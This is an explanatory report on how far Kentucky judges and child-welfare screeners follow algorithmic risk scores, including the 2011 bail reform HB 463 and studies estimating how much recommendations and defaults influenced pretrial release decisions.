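# How far judges and child-welfare workers follow algorithmic risk scores

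## What do the scores say, and what counts as following one?

A risk score is a number, computed from a person's or family's records, that ranks people or families by how likely a later event is, such as a new arrest or a child's removal from home. Courts and child-welfare agencies across the United States give these scores to the officials who decide what happens to a defendant, an offender or a report of abuse. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) cites a 2020 survey that found dozens of different tools in criminal justice, with at least one in every state. The score is usually advice, and a human makes the decision. Finding out how far officials follow the advice requires field data, and the answer depends a good deal on what "follow" means.

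### Three decisions

After an arrest, a judge sets the conditions for releasing the defendant before trial. The main choice is between non-financial release, where the defendant owes no money (Albright calls this "lenient bail"), and money bail, where he must pay to be released. *Who decides?* (McKay 2025) describes a Kentucky defendant who, in 2018, could not pay $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. By law, the judge should set the lowest bail that will secure the defendant's appearance in court and keep the public safe. The judge therefore has to predict pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends.

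Kentucky's procedure for this decision is unusually simple. A pretrial officer, employed by the court, interviews the defendant after booking, calculates the score and phones a judge within 24 hours. The judge decides in a few minutes, without the defendant on the line and before any prosecutor has reviewed the charges. Albright listened to eight sample calls available on the state's pretrial website in 2019. The officers gave the judge the defendant's name, age, risk information and charges, and an account of the incident that quoted the police report.

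A sentencing judge sees the offender much later, after a conviction, with a fuller file and more time. Virginia gives its judges the Nonviolent Risk Assessment (NVRA), which identifies drug and property offenders for sentences other than prison. The tool predicts future offending in general, but a sentence has purposes besides preventing it. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges departed systematically from the tool's recommendations, and took this to suggest that the judges had other aims.

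When someone calls a child-abuse hotline to report that a child may be in danger, a child-welfare worker called a screener decides whether to screen the report in, which sends it for investigation, or screen it out, which closes it. The screener bases this decision on the caller's account and any agency records about the family. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) adds a score from 1 to 20 to this information.

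### From checklist to risk level

The tool that Kentucky used in 2011, the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, is simple enough to work by hand. The state's pretrial agency fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each fact adds to the chance of misconduct, to its own administrative records. The result was a list of twelve yes-or-no questions with fixed points for each answer. Albright reproduces the version in force from 18 March 2011 to the end of June 2013:

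| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| New charge while an earlier case is pending | 7 |
| Past conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| No verified local address for the past twelve months | 2 |
| Active warrant for failure to appear, or a past failure to appear for a felony or misdemeanor | 2 |
| Past misdemeanor convictions | 2 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 |
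| Current charge is a Class A, B or C felony | 1 |
| Past failure to appear for a criminal traffic violation | 1 |
| Past felony convictions | 1 |
| Past convictions for violent crime | 1 |
| On probation or parole from a felony conviction | 1 |

The officer adds up the points to get a total from 0 to 24. A total of 0–5 means low risk, 6–13 moderate and 14–24 high, and the judge hears only this risk level.

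The weights do not match how serious the facts sound. A pending case alone puts a defendant in the moderate-risk group. A man charged with a Class C felony while on felony probation, with past convictions for a felony and for a violent crime, gets 4 points in total for those facts, which puts him in the low-risk group if nothing else on the list applies to him.

Small revisions to the scoring can also move people between risk levels. Until 18 March 2011, Kentucky gave 4 points for a past failure to appear and 2 for felony probation; it then reduced these to 2 and 1. A defendant whose only points came from a past failure to appear, a felony conviction and a current term of felony probation had 7 points under the older table, which made him moderate risk, and 4 under the newer one, which made him low risk.

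Other tools range from similar checklists to much more complex models. The Arnold Foundation developed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which more than 40 counties use. The PSA adds up whole-number weights on nine factors, and its developers derived the weights from 750,000 observations. COMPAS, another pretrial tool, takes hundreds of inputs, and outsiders cannot see how it combines them.

Grouping scores into levels discards information. A Kentucky judge was given the same level for a 6 and a 13, but a different one for a 14. Albright found that non-financial release became less common as scores rose from 0 to 5 but hardly varied between 6 and 13. Albright thinks this is probably because judges can recognize a nearly clean record within moments on the phone but find longer histories hard to tell apart. The levels are also only relative. A judge who hears "high" learns that the defendant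 is riskier than one rated "moderate", but not whether one in five such defendants would miss court or one in two.

### Score, recommendation and default

A risk score or level comes with a recommendation only when a policy attaches an action to it. In June 2011, Kentucky's legislature, in a law known as HB 463, attached non-financial release to the low and moderate levels and nothing to the high level. The scoring stayed the same. Albright calculates that a cut-off at 4 points, instead of 14, would have matched how often judges were already granting non-financial release. Either cut-off fits the same ranking of defendants. A regression cannot settle which one to use, because that depends on how much detention a government will accept to prevent a given amount of misconduct.

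A default is the action that takes effect unless the official changes it, or the option already selected on a form or screen. A judge may be able to ignore a recommendation without comment, but to depart from a default she has to do something, even if only give a reason. An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation or the default.

Albright arranges decision systems along a line, from the least to the most reliant on an algorithm:

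1. The official receives no information from an algorithm.
2. The official receives a prediction, such as a score or level, and nothing more.
3. The official receives a prediction and a recommendation.
4. A rule based on the algorithm dictates the outcome.

In June 2011 Kentucky moved from prediction alone to prediction with a recommendation. This change is unusually useful to researchers because most places introduce both at once, so nobody can tell which one changed the decisions. An agency can also combine two of these arrangements in a single tool by attaching a default only to the highest scores.

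Research that finds an algorithm better than human judges typically compares no algorithm with a binding rule, although in practice humans usually keep the final say. Field studies mostly compare no algorithm with one of the scheme's two middle settings, and they often don't distinguish prediction from recommendation.

### Agreement and influence

The easiest thing to count is the agreement rate, which Allegheny County calls the concurrence rate. It is the share of cases in which the decision matches the recommendation:

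agreement rate = P(decision = recommendation)

A decision that matches the score counts as agreement, whatever the judge's reason. A judge who never looked at the score and would have released the defendant anyway still counts as agreeing. Albright's court data do not record what the officer and the judge discussed on each call, so some matches may come from calls where nobody mentioned the risk level.

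Influence is the change in decisions that showing the score or recommendation causes. For a recommendation of release:

influence = P(release with the tool) − P(release without the tool), in the same cases

An invented example shows how far the two can diverge. Two courts each have 100 defendants whom the tool recommends for release.

| Invented figures | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Judges would release without the tool | 60 | 20 |
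| Judges release with the tool | 66 | 40 |
| Agreement rate | 66% | 40% |
| Influence | 6 percentage points | 20 percentage points |

Agreement rates alone can mislead. The judges in court A agreed with the tool more often, but it changed more than three times as many outcomes in court B. Court A would have held fewer people without the tool, which explains only part of the gap. Assuming the tool led neither court to hold anyone it would otherwise have released, it led court A to release 6 of the 40 people it would otherwise have held (15 percent) and court B to release 20 of 80 (25 percent).

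Influence measured this way is a net figure, so it can hide changes in both directions. Court A would also reach 66 if its judges released 11 people they would otherwise have held and held 5 they would otherwise have released. The agreement rate is a worse measure of following because an agency can raise it without changing any decisions, by recommending what its officials already do.

A 2018 brief from the American Constitution Society reports that risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little effect on judges' incarceration decisions, and that judges differed enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. The law-review article *Judging Risk* also reports that use varied widely among Virginia's sentencing judges. A statewide agreement rate averages over these differences. The judge with the highest agreement rate may be responding to the tool, or may have been sentencing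 that way for years before it was introduced.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Researchers can tell whether officials follow the scores by looking at their decisions, which courts record whether or not the defendant goes free. Judging whether officials are right to depart from the scores also requires data on outcomes, many of which do not exist. A defendant in jail cannot skip court or commit a crime in the community, so pretrial misconduct appears only among people who were released. This is the selective outcomes problem, or "selective labels" in the technical literature. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes earlier bail decisions as censoring the outcomes that risk tools exist to predict.

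*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses the problem as Y = Z × Y*. In the bail setting, Y* is 1 if the defendant would commit misconduct when free and 0 if he would not. Z is 1 if he goes free and 0 if he stays in jail, and Y is what the researcher observes. Y is therefore 0 for everyone in jail, whatever Y* is.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 defendants have the same score. Judges release 70 of them, and 14 of the 70 commit misconduct, a rate of 20 percent. If the judges chose the other 30 at random, about 6 of those would also have committed misconduct if released, and the rate for the whole group would be about 20 percent. But if the judges held the more dangerous people because they noticed something the checklist leaves out, such as a threat in the police report, 15 of the 30 might have committed misconduct, which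 would make the group's rate 29 percent. The data alone show only that the rate is between 14 and 44 percent.

An analyst who assumes judges choose at random will count some detentions as mistakes when the judge had good grounds for them. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) considers it likely that judges making pretrial release decisions have information missing from the data, and warns that ignoring this produces misleading evaluations. Outcomes are also missing where they matter most, in cases where the judge and the tool disagree. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) explains that when an algorithm recommends releasing someone whom the judge detained, nobody observes how the release would have gone.

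Researchers can report a range, like the 14 to 44 percent above, or add assumptions to get a single number. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* contains both kinds of results. The single-number results require that, among people with the same recorded facts, release is unrelated to unrecorded risk, and that every kind of defendant had a real chance of release. A judge who hears the police report and acts on it violates the first condition, so estimates that rely on it are somewhat suspect in bail cases.

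Officials face the same gap when they try to learn from experience. McKay points out that a judge's error becomes visible only after a lenient decision, because nobody can show that a detained defendant would have come to court, and that this imbalance may push decision-makers toward harshness. In hotline screening, the information is missing after the lenient decision instead, because once a screener closes a report, no investigator finds out whether the child was in danger.

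### How researchers estimate influence

Because a judge decides each case only once, either with the tool or without it, researchers have to compare decisions in similar cases. Studies of risk scores mostly find these cases in one of three ways.

A **before-and-after comparison with a control group** takes the change in decisions among cases that a new policy affected and subtracts the change among cases it did not affect. In Kentucky, high-risk cases can serve as the control group because HB 463 attached no recommendation to them. If non-financial release rose from 30 to 45 percent where there was a new recommendation and from 15 to 17 percent where there was none (invented figures), the estimate would be 15 − 2 = 13 percentage points. The method assumes that decisions in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy, so the estimate is wrong if something else affected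 only one group at the same time. This was a real danger in Kentucky because HB 463, among other changes, required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors. That could have changed the mix of defendants who came before a judge, so Albright dropped those offenses from the data.

**Regression discontinuity** compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. Kentucky defendants with 13 and 14 points had nearly the same predicted risk, but the judge heard "moderate" for one and "high" for the other. A sudden drop in release between them suggests that the level, or a policy that depends on it, had an effect. The method requires everything else to change smoothly across the cut-off. In Kentucky, however, the share of defendants with a past felony conviction rose from about 40 to 60 percent at that point, and after June 2011 the level and the recommendation changed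 there together. Albright therefore measured the drop at the same cut-off before the law took effect and subtracted it from the later drop. Even a sound estimate applies only to cases near the cut-off, so it may not hold for a defendant with 2 points.

In a randomized trial, a lottery determines in which cases the official sees the score. With enough cases, the two groups are alike in everything else, including unrecorded facts, so the difference in decisions is the tool's influence. The difficulties are mostly practical. A judge who sees scores in half of her cases may apply what she learns to the other half, which would shrink the measured difference. A result from one county under one policy also may not hold in another. A trial allows a fair comparison of total detention and total misconduct between the two groups, but even a trial cannot show what the people in jail would have done if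 released.

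## Did Kentucky's judges follow the scores after the 2011 bail reform?

Kentucky's judges overrode the new default for most defendants. They did grant non-financial release much more often after HB 463 took effect in June 2011, but few extra people got out of jail as a result. By January 2016, more than half of the increase in non-financial release had disappeared.

### What the law changed

Kentucky already had much of what it needed for the 2011 reform. The state abolished bail bonding for profit in 1976 and created a statewide agency to interview and assess defendants (Kentucky Pretrial Services, *Pretrial Reform in Kentucky*, 2013). According to Stevenson and Doleac's 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society, the state has used some kind of pretrial algorithm since the 1970s, though judges did not use it consistently. By 2010, a decade of growth in the jail and prison population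 had put a serious burden on the state budget, and reformers offered risk assessment as a way to reduce it.

HB 463 required judges to consider the risk assessment, which had been optional, and made non-financial release the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Under the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), a judge "shall order" a low-risk defendant released either on his own recognizance, which is a promise to return, or on an unsecured bond, under which he pays nothing up front and owes money only if he breaks the terms. A moderate-risk defendant gets the same release, but the judge must consider adding conditions such as GPS monitoring, drug testing or closer supervision.

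The law's wording left judges considerable discretion. They had to release a defendant if he posed a low risk of flight, was likely to appear for trial and was unlikely to endanger others. As first enacted, this section did not mention the risk assessment. An amended version, *Pretrial release and bail options of verified and eligible defendant*, took effect in July 2012 and required courts to consider the assessment along with an older list of factors. It also limited the duty to release to defendants whom pretrial officers could interview and identify. Under either version, a judge could still conclude that a defendant assessed as low risk was likely to flee, and would then have no duty to release him.

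According to Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, the main study of the reform, the Kentucky Supreme Court confirmed in an order that the law did not limit judges' discretion. A judge could override the default in a few seconds on the phone by giving a reason aloud, and the words "flight risk" were enough.

Demontez Campbell's case shows how a judge could override the tool. The online news outlet The Intercept reported in 2020 that police had arrested him two years earlier for third-degree burglary, after what he described as a domestic dispute at his own house in Hardin County. The tool rated him moderate risk. He came from Louisville, about an hour's drive away, and the authorities considered him a flight risk. The judge set bail at $15,000, which Campbell, who worked at a Subway restaurant, could not pay. He spent six months in jail, then pleaded guilty and received five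 years of probation. The bail was an override because the statute called for release without cash bail at a moderate rating, although The Intercept writes that the rating meant he had to pay it.

The Intercept reports that nobody oversees how Kentucky's judges use the scores and that judges who ignore them face no penalty. HB 463, the 2011 reform, left the decision with judges and made its default easy to set aside, so it could have had a large effect only if judges agreed with that default.

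### More release without money, little more release

Stevenson analyzed 1,030,732 criminal cases from 2009 to 2016 to see whether the trend in bail decisions changed around the date the law took effect. Non-financial release rose sharply for the two groups that the default covered and hardly at all for the group it left out. The last column below, calculated from her figures, gives the rise as a share of the defendants who would not have received non-financial release at the old rate.

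| Risk level | Before the law | After the law | Change in percentage points | Share of the remaining defendants whose outcome changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 57% | 22 | 34% |
| Moderate | 15% | 31% | 16 | 19% |
| High | 5% | 7% | 2 | 2% |

If the law caused the rise, it changed the outcome for about a third of the low-risk defendants it could have affected and about a fifth of the moderate-risk ones. Judges clearly responded to the law, but they still overrode the default for 43 percent of low-risk defendants and 69 percent of moderate-risk defendants, even while the law was new and compliance was near its peak.

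The effect on jail was much smaller. The share of all defendants released within three days, on any terms, rose only from 63 to 67 percent. Stevenson explains that many of the people who now received non-financial release would previously have received a low bail and paid it. These defendants no longer had to pay bail, and keeping $250, for example, may matter a great deal to a poor family, but they would have been released that week either way.

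The Intercept, citing Stevenson's study, reports that release without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change. If 13 more defendants in every 100 had no bail to pay but only 4 more got out within three days, then roughly 9 of the 13 would have got out anyway. This assumes that judges treated everyone else as before. If they also raised bail for some of the defendants who still had to pay, more than 4 of the 13 may have got out because of the law, while other people stayed in jail because of it.

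The pattern suggests that judges changed their decisions mostly in cases they already considered safe. A judge who sets bail at an amount the defendant can easily pay has in effect decided to release him, so waiving the money is a small change. If she sets an amount he can't pay, she has in effect decided to hold him. HB 463 applied the same default to both defendants, but judges seem to have accepted it more readily for the one they were already willing to release.

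Judges also differed widely from one another. Stevenson and Doleac ranked Kentucky's judges by the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants to whom they granted non-financial release. Some granted it to more than 70 percent and others to almost nobody. The median judge granted it to 37 percent, and so overrode the default in almost two-thirds of the cases it covered. A defendant's chance of release without paying therefore depended heavily on which judge decided the case, even though the statute and the scoring were the same throughout the state.

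### The $100-a-day credit

HB 463 also contained a safeguard for people who could not pay bail. The statute gave a defendant $100 of credit toward his bail for each day or part of a day he spent in jail, and required his release once the credit covered the bail. On paper, this limited detention for inability to pay to 5 days on a $500 bail and 50 days on a $5,000 bail.

Stevenson found that defendants rarely received the credit. The statute excludes violent offenders, people convicted of certain sexual offenses, and anyone the court finds to be a flight risk or a danger to others. Judges could also override the release default on those last two grounds, so a defendant found to be a flight risk could lose both the non-financial release and the credit that would have shortened his detention.

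A judge who denies release under the credit must write down the reasons, but the section does not require written reasons for overriding the release default itself. The original text required the court to order release once the credit was sufficient, and the 2012 amendment removed that step.

Two cases show how the exclusion could lengthen a jail stay. The Kentucky defendant in McKay's account spent 83 days in jail on a bail of $7,500, which the credit would have covered in 75 days. The credit would have covered Campbell's $15,000 bail in 150 days, about a month less than he spent in jail, but the authorities had labeled him a flight risk. These cases prove nothing about the state as a whole, but they are consistent with Stevenson's finding.

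### The return to old habits

More than half of the increase in non-financial release was gone by January 2016. The total release rate fell further, and by 2015 it was lower than before the law. "Judges were going back to their prior ways", Stevenson told The Intercept. Ashley Spalding, research director at the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, also told the outlet that judges often disregarded the tool.

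These two declines probably need different explanations. If judges had only stopped following the default, both rates would have drifted back to where they started. The non-financial release rate fell toward its old level but was still somewhat above it at the start of 2016, while the total release rate fell below its old level. More defendants were being released without paying than before the law, but fewer were being released overall, so those who had to pay must have been getting out less often. Higher bail amounts, poorer defendants or more serious charges could each have caused this, and none of these is strictly a return to old habits.

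It is uncertain why compliance faded, but Stevenson and Doleac point to the incentives of elected judges. Kentucky's circuit judges, who handle felony trials, run in nonpartisan elections for eight-year terms. It is commonly believed that voters punish a judge for releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime, but may not notice when she jails someone harmless. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a mandatory score could in theory give such a judge political cover for a lenient decision. In Kentucky it seems to have given little cover, perhaps because the law officially left every release decision to the judge.

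Judges also faced elections in 2011, so electoral pressure explains why they overrode the default better than it explains why they did so more often over time. A cause that built up gradually would fit the increase better. Each year after the law, a judge would have heard of more defendants who missed court or committed new crimes after she released them under the default. Because only lenient errors become visible, as McKay points out, this experience could slowly push her back toward money bail. Or the effect of the attention and training that came with the new law may have worn off. The court data can't distinguish between these explanations.

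Kentucky replaced its checklist with the PSA in mid-2013, partway through this decline, and was the first state to pilot the tool. Stevenson found almost no change in release rates when the state switched.

The lack of change is informative because the switch changed the prediction but kept the release default. If judges had been overriding the default because they distrusted a homemade checklist, a better-researched tool should have persuaded some of them to follow the default, but it apparently did not. However, the two tools draw on much of the same criminal history, and if they placed most defendants at the same risk level, judges would have had little new to respond to. The switch shows that replacing the tool was not enough to revive compliance, but it is weaker evidence of how judges would respond to a prediction that differed sharply from the old one.

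### Missed court dates and new arrests

Pretrial releases rose only slightly after the law, and Stevenson found that failures to appear and rearrests before trial rose too. Supporters of risk assessment had hoped for fewer people in jail with little or no increase in crime.

HB 463 could have produced these increases in two ways. First, more people were free. If 4 more defendants in every 100 got out, at most 4 more in every 100 could miss court or be rearrested for that reason, and the real number would be well below 4 because most released defendants do neither. Second, many people who would have left jail anyway were now released on their own recognizance, so they no longer had a deposit of, say, $500 to come back to court for. This second group was probably larger, at about 9 in every 100 by the rough estimate above. Losing the deposit requirement would mainly affect missed court dates,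 since a deposit gives a defendant less reason to avoid a new arrest than to appear in court.

If the increase in missed court dates came mostly from the loss of deposits, jailing more people would be an expensive way to reverse it, and text-message reminders or help with transport might work as well. If it came from people newly released, the judges who had been holding them were right about at least some. Statewide rates from before and after the law cannot show which cause mattered more.

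Officials' assessments of the reform were more positive than these findings. Kentucky Pretrial Services published a favorable account of its results in 2013, which Stevenson disputes. In 2016, according to The Intercept, 67 current and former district and state attorneys described Kentucky's program as "very effective". By then the release rate had fallen below where it was before the law.

### How the headline figures fit together

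Accounts of HB 463 quote several percentages that seem to conflict. They mostly cover different people or different periods.

| Figure | What it measures | People and period |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Would get non-financial release if every judge followed the default | All defendants, under the law |
| 34% | Got non-financial release | All defendants, just after the law |
| 29% | Got non-financial release | All defendants, including the later years of decline |
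| 37% | Median judge's rate of non-financial release | Low- and moderate-risk defendants |
| 67% | Got out within three days, on any terms | All defendants, just after the law |

The most quoted comparison is between the 90 percent expected under full compliance with the default and the 29 percent seen in practice. It fairly summarizes how far practice fell short, but the 29 percent understates the initial response because it includes years when judges were already reverting. The 34 percent is a better measure of what judges did when the law was new, and it was still 56 percentage points below full compliance.

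Neither figure measures how much the scores influenced judges. A rise of 13 points implies that the rate was about 21 percent before the law, so the law closed roughly a fifth of the gap between 21 and 90 percent.

The rises by risk level do not quite match the statewide rise of 13 points. If nine in ten defendants were low or moderate risk, rises of 22, 16 and 2 points would average at least 14.6 points. The risk-level and statewide figures must therefore cover slightly different cases or months, or adjust for different things. The discrepancy is too small to change the conclusion.

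A larger problem affects a claim in the 2018 brief. Stevenson and Doleac write there that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63 to 67 percent, and that full compliance would have raised it by 37 points. Stevenson's article gives the 63 and 67 percent for all defendants, including those at high risk. The 37 points are simply the distance from 63 to 100. Low- and moderate-risk defendants presumably got out more often than the average defendant even before the law, so the increase available to them was probably smaller than 37 points. (The median judge's 37 percent is a separate figure that happens to be the same number.)

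### Was it the law, and which part of it?

Stevenson compares decisions before and after June 2011, so anything else that changed at that moment could explain part of the difference. The strongest evidence that the law caused the increase in non-financial release is the timing and the pattern across risk levels. Release jumped when the law took effect, whereas crime and local politics tend to change over months or years. It jumped for the two risk levels with a default and barely moved for the third, and Albright's comparison relies on this contrast.

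HB 463 was a large criminal-justice bill, so the timing of the rises cannot separate the default's effect from those of the bill's other provisions. One of these, the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release of defendant charged with offense*, requires release on recognizance or unsecured bond for people facing drug charges that carry presumptive probation, where probation is the expected sentence on conviction. A judge can again refuse if she finds a flight risk or a danger. This rule depends on the charge, not the score. If such defendants were mostly low or moderate risk, it would have produced the same pattern as the default, with a rise in those two groups and little change in the high-risk group. It may therefore account for some of the 22- and 16-point rises.

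Changes in who was arrested probably make a simple before-and-after comparison understate how much more lenient judges became toward similar defendants. The bill replaced arrests with citations for many misdemeanors, which kept some of the mildest cases away from bail judges. The remaining defendants would have been harder to release, on average.

A change to the scoring in March 2011, less than three months before the law took effect, may also have hidden some of the judges' response. The defendants it moved from moderate to low risk had longer records than the typical low-risk defendant and shorter ones than the typical moderate-risk defendant, so moving them would tend to lower the release rate in both groups even if no judge changed a decision. This doesn't affect the statewide rates, but it does affect the figures by risk level to the extent that the earlier period includes cases scored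 under the old points.

Nine counties, including Boone, Kenton and Campbell, had also begun piloting a bail schedule, a list of preset bail terms, in January 2010, according to the state's public defender agency (Kentucky Department of Public Advocacy, 2011). The pilot aimed to release more people sooner and save the counties jail money. The Supreme Court extended it to June 2012, with some changes, partly to study how HB 463 affected it. The pilot cannot explain a statewide jump in June 2011, because it covered only nine counties and started 17 months earlier. But it may have raised release rates in those counties beforehand, which would make the later change there look smaller.

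The evidence for the initial jump is therefore stronger than the evidence about the decline. A trend can show convincingly that something happened in a particular month, but it is much weaker evidence of why a rate drifted downward over the next four and a half years. Explaining the decline requires estimating what would have happened without the law, and that estimate becomes more speculative each year. If drug arrests increased or charges became more serious, the rate could have fallen even though judges treated each type of case as they had in 2011. Stevenson interprets the decline as judges returning to their habits, which is plausible because the default and its easy overrides stayed in force, but her data are better evidence of the decline than of its cause.

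### Kentucky after 2016

Stevenson's data end in 2016, and there is little statewide evidence from later years. *Disparate Justice*, a Kentucky Center for Economic Policy report that draws on 2018 figures, finds that nearly 60 percent of cases were subject to money bail. That leaves a little over 40 percent without money bail, which looks like an improvement on the 29 or 34 percent in Stevenson's study.

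The two figures may not be comparable, because the sources may count cases at different stages and because by 2018 Kentucky was releasing some defendants before a judge had considered their cases. The newer figure may therefore reflect a change in who made the decision more than a change in how judges decided. It also does not suggest that judges had come to accept the default. If high-risk defendants still made up about a tenth of the total, and all of them had to pay, then at least half of all cases would still have involved a low- or moderate-risk defendant with money bail. Judges would then have been overriding the default in more than half of the cases it covered.

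The default was still in place in January 2025, when the Kentucky Revised Statutes required judges to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money up front and denied the $100 credit to anyone found to be a flight risk or a danger. The Intercept reported in 2020 that one bill would have required judges to detain high-risk defendants and ended the obligation to release low-risk ones, but that the bill never got out of committee.

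A newer bill, which the Kentucky General Assembly (2025) prepared in December 2025 for its next session, would change the default more thoroughly. It would remove the unsecured bond from the low-risk default, leaving release on recognizance. It would also sort low-risk defendants by charge, so that some people accused of serious felonies could face extra nonfinancial conditions. The bill would delete the low-risk clause's wording about flight, appearance and danger, which judges have been able to use to justify overrides. The new wording refers to low risk "as determined under" another subsection, so the effect on overrides would depend on whether that subsection bases the determination on the score or leaves it to the judge.

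## Do judges respond to the prediction or to the recommendation attached to it?

Kentucky's judges seem to have responded to both the prediction and the recommendation. HB 463 added a recommendation to a risk level that was already available to judges, and this raised non-financial release by about 5 or 6 percentage points for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off. The risk level itself also affected judges' decisions, at least where it changed from "low" to "moderate". It is harder to establish why a recommendation would influence a judge who already knows the risk level.

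These estimates come from Albright, who tried to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the rest of the law. HB 463 took effect on 8 June 2011, and the scoring did not change between March 2011 and June 2013. A defendant rated moderate in May 2011 therefore had the same predicted risk as one rated moderate in July, but only the July rating came with a recommendation of release without money bail. Albright left out cases scored under the older formula, which also counted a 13 as high risk.

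### Risk and blame

Albright models a judge who worries about her reputation. If the judge releases a defendant without money bail and he misses court or commits a crime, the public sees a mistake and blames her. If she sets money bail and he can't pay, he stays in jail, and she bears some cost for holding a person whom nobody can show to be dangerous. She sets money bail when

P(misconduct) × blame for a bad release > P(detention) × cost of detaining

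P(misconduct) is the judge's estimate of the chance that the defendant will miss court or be rearrested if she sets no money bail. P(detention) is the chance that money bail will keep him in jail.

Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 20 percent chance of misconduct if released and a 50 percent chance of being unable to pay money bail. She would receive 10 units of blame if she released him without money bail and he committed misconduct, and 3 units if he were detained because he could not pay (all figures are invented). Her expected blame is 0.2 × 10 = 2 for release without money bail and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for money bail, so she sets money bail. If a recommendation to release him lowers the blame for misconduct from 10 units to 7, the expected blame for release falls to 1.4, and she releases him even though she still thinks the chance of misconduct is 20 percent.

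The model's predictions depend on what a recommendation does. If it only informs the judge about risk, HB 463 should have changed nothing, because a recommendation to release meant that the defendant's risk level was low or moderate, and the officer could already tell the judge that in May. If a recommendation also reduces blame, non-financial release should have become more common for scores below 14 and stayed the same for scores of 14 and above.

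### Release rose at every score below 14

Albright tested these predictions on about 131,000 first bail decisions by district judges. The state's data include each defendant's risk level but not the score, so she reconstructed the scores from the facts used to calculate them.

Non-financial release rose by 15 percentage points more among low- and moderate-risk defendants than among high-risk ones. The rate had been 31 percent before the law, so the increase was about half. The paper's appendix gives 16 to 17 points for a somewhat larger set of 142,466 cases. The 15-point difference fits Stevenson's statewide rise of 13 points, because nine in ten defendants were low or moderate risk and nine-tenths of 15 is 13.5.

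The increase also appeared at every score from 0 to 13, with estimates between 10 and 20 percentage points. Non-financial release rose by 14.8 points from a base of 60 percent among defendants with a score of 0, and by 10.1 points from a base of 18 percent among those with a score of 13, a much larger relative increase.

These results contradict the idea that a recommendation only conveys a prediction, provided that nothing else in June 2011 favored low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright found no sign that the groups were already diverging, but she had only a few monthly figures from before the law. The bill's separate release rule for certain drug charges could also have produced the same pattern.

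### Between 13 and 14

Albright's comparison at the high-risk cut-off largely avoids the problem with the drug rule. That rule depends on the charge, so it applies in the same way to defendants who score 13 and those who score 14. It could distort the comparison only if the kinds of charges changed abruptly between those scores, and Albright found that most characteristics of defendants and cases did not change abruptly there.

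After the law, crossing from high to moderate risk raised the chance of non-financial release by 12.7 percentage points. Part of that increase came from the change in risk level and the difference in felony records, which had produced a 6.5-point increase before June 2011. Subtracting the earlier increase leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation, a rise of about 40 percent from the 16 percent release rate at a score of 14.

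The estimate for a score of 13 was larger, at 10.1 points, when Albright compared defendants with that score to all high-risk defendants. It can differ from the 6.2-point estimate because the comparison at the cut-off relies on defendants with scores close to 14. The 6.2-point estimate is more cautious, but it depends heavily on the jump before the law, which Albright could measure much less precisely than the jump after it.

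### Judges who had not been using the levels

If some judges ignored the risk levels when they were optional but heard them once HB 463 made them mandatory, part of the 6.2 points would come from the level rather than the recommendation.

Albright estimated how many judges were already using the levels by looking at the lower cut-off, between scores of 5 and 6, where the level changes from low to moderate. Defendants on both sides of this cut-off received no recommendation of non-financial release before the law, and all of them received one after it. Any growth in the jump at the cut-off should therefore reflect greater use of the levels.

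| Jump in non-financial release at the cut-off | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Low instead of moderate (5 and 6) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Moderate instead of high (13 and 14) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |

The correction takes four steps:

1. The earlier jump at the lower cut-off was 7.9 ÷ 9.9, or 80 percent, of the later one. Albright infers that judges consulted the levels in about 80 percent of cases before the law.
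2. At the upper cut-off, suppose that the level caused the whole of the earlier 6.5-point jump and that felony records caused none of it. If only 80 percent of cases felt the level's effect, its full effect would be 6.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 8.1 points.
3. The law then extended the level's effect to the other 20 percent of cases, which adds 0.2 × 8.1, or about 1.6 points, to the later jump.
4. Removing this from the 6.2 points leaves about 4.6 points for the recommendation.

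If felony records instead caused all of the earlier jump, the level had no effect at this cut-off, so the recommendation's effect is the full 6.2 percentage points. The true figure should lie between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which is 29 to 39 percent of the 16 percent base. Albright rounds this to 30–40 percent.

The percentages depend on the baseline rate used. Before the law, judges granted non-financial release to 18 percent of defendants with a score of 13, and relative to that rate the same effect is 26 to 34 percent. For defendants near the cut-off, Albright's March 2024 draft gave an older figure of 50 percent, which McKay repeats, and another early abstract gave 40 percent.

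The range of 4.6 to 6.2 covers uncertainty about what caused the earlier jump, but not the sampling error in each estimate. It also depends on the 80 percent figure being correct. The growth from 7.9 to 9.9 points was not statistically significant, so judges may have been using the levels in nearly every case all along, which would put the recommendation's effect close to 6.2. The lower end of the range would reach zero only if judges had used the levels in about half of cases.

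The lower cut-off is also an imperfect test of how often judges used the levels, because HB 463's extra conditions for moderate-risk defendants slightly changed the advice there. If this change made judges more willing to ask moderate-risk defendants for money, it would have enlarged the later jump. The 80 percent would then be too low, and the recommendation's effect would be nearer the top of Albright's range.

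Albright also looked at cases where a judge would learn almost nothing from the risk level. These people, 7 percent of her data, had been arrested for a misdemeanor and had a score of 0, meaning no past convictions, missed court dates or pending case. Their rate of non-financial release still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66 percent, so the law changed the outcome for about four in ten of those who would otherwise have had to pay.

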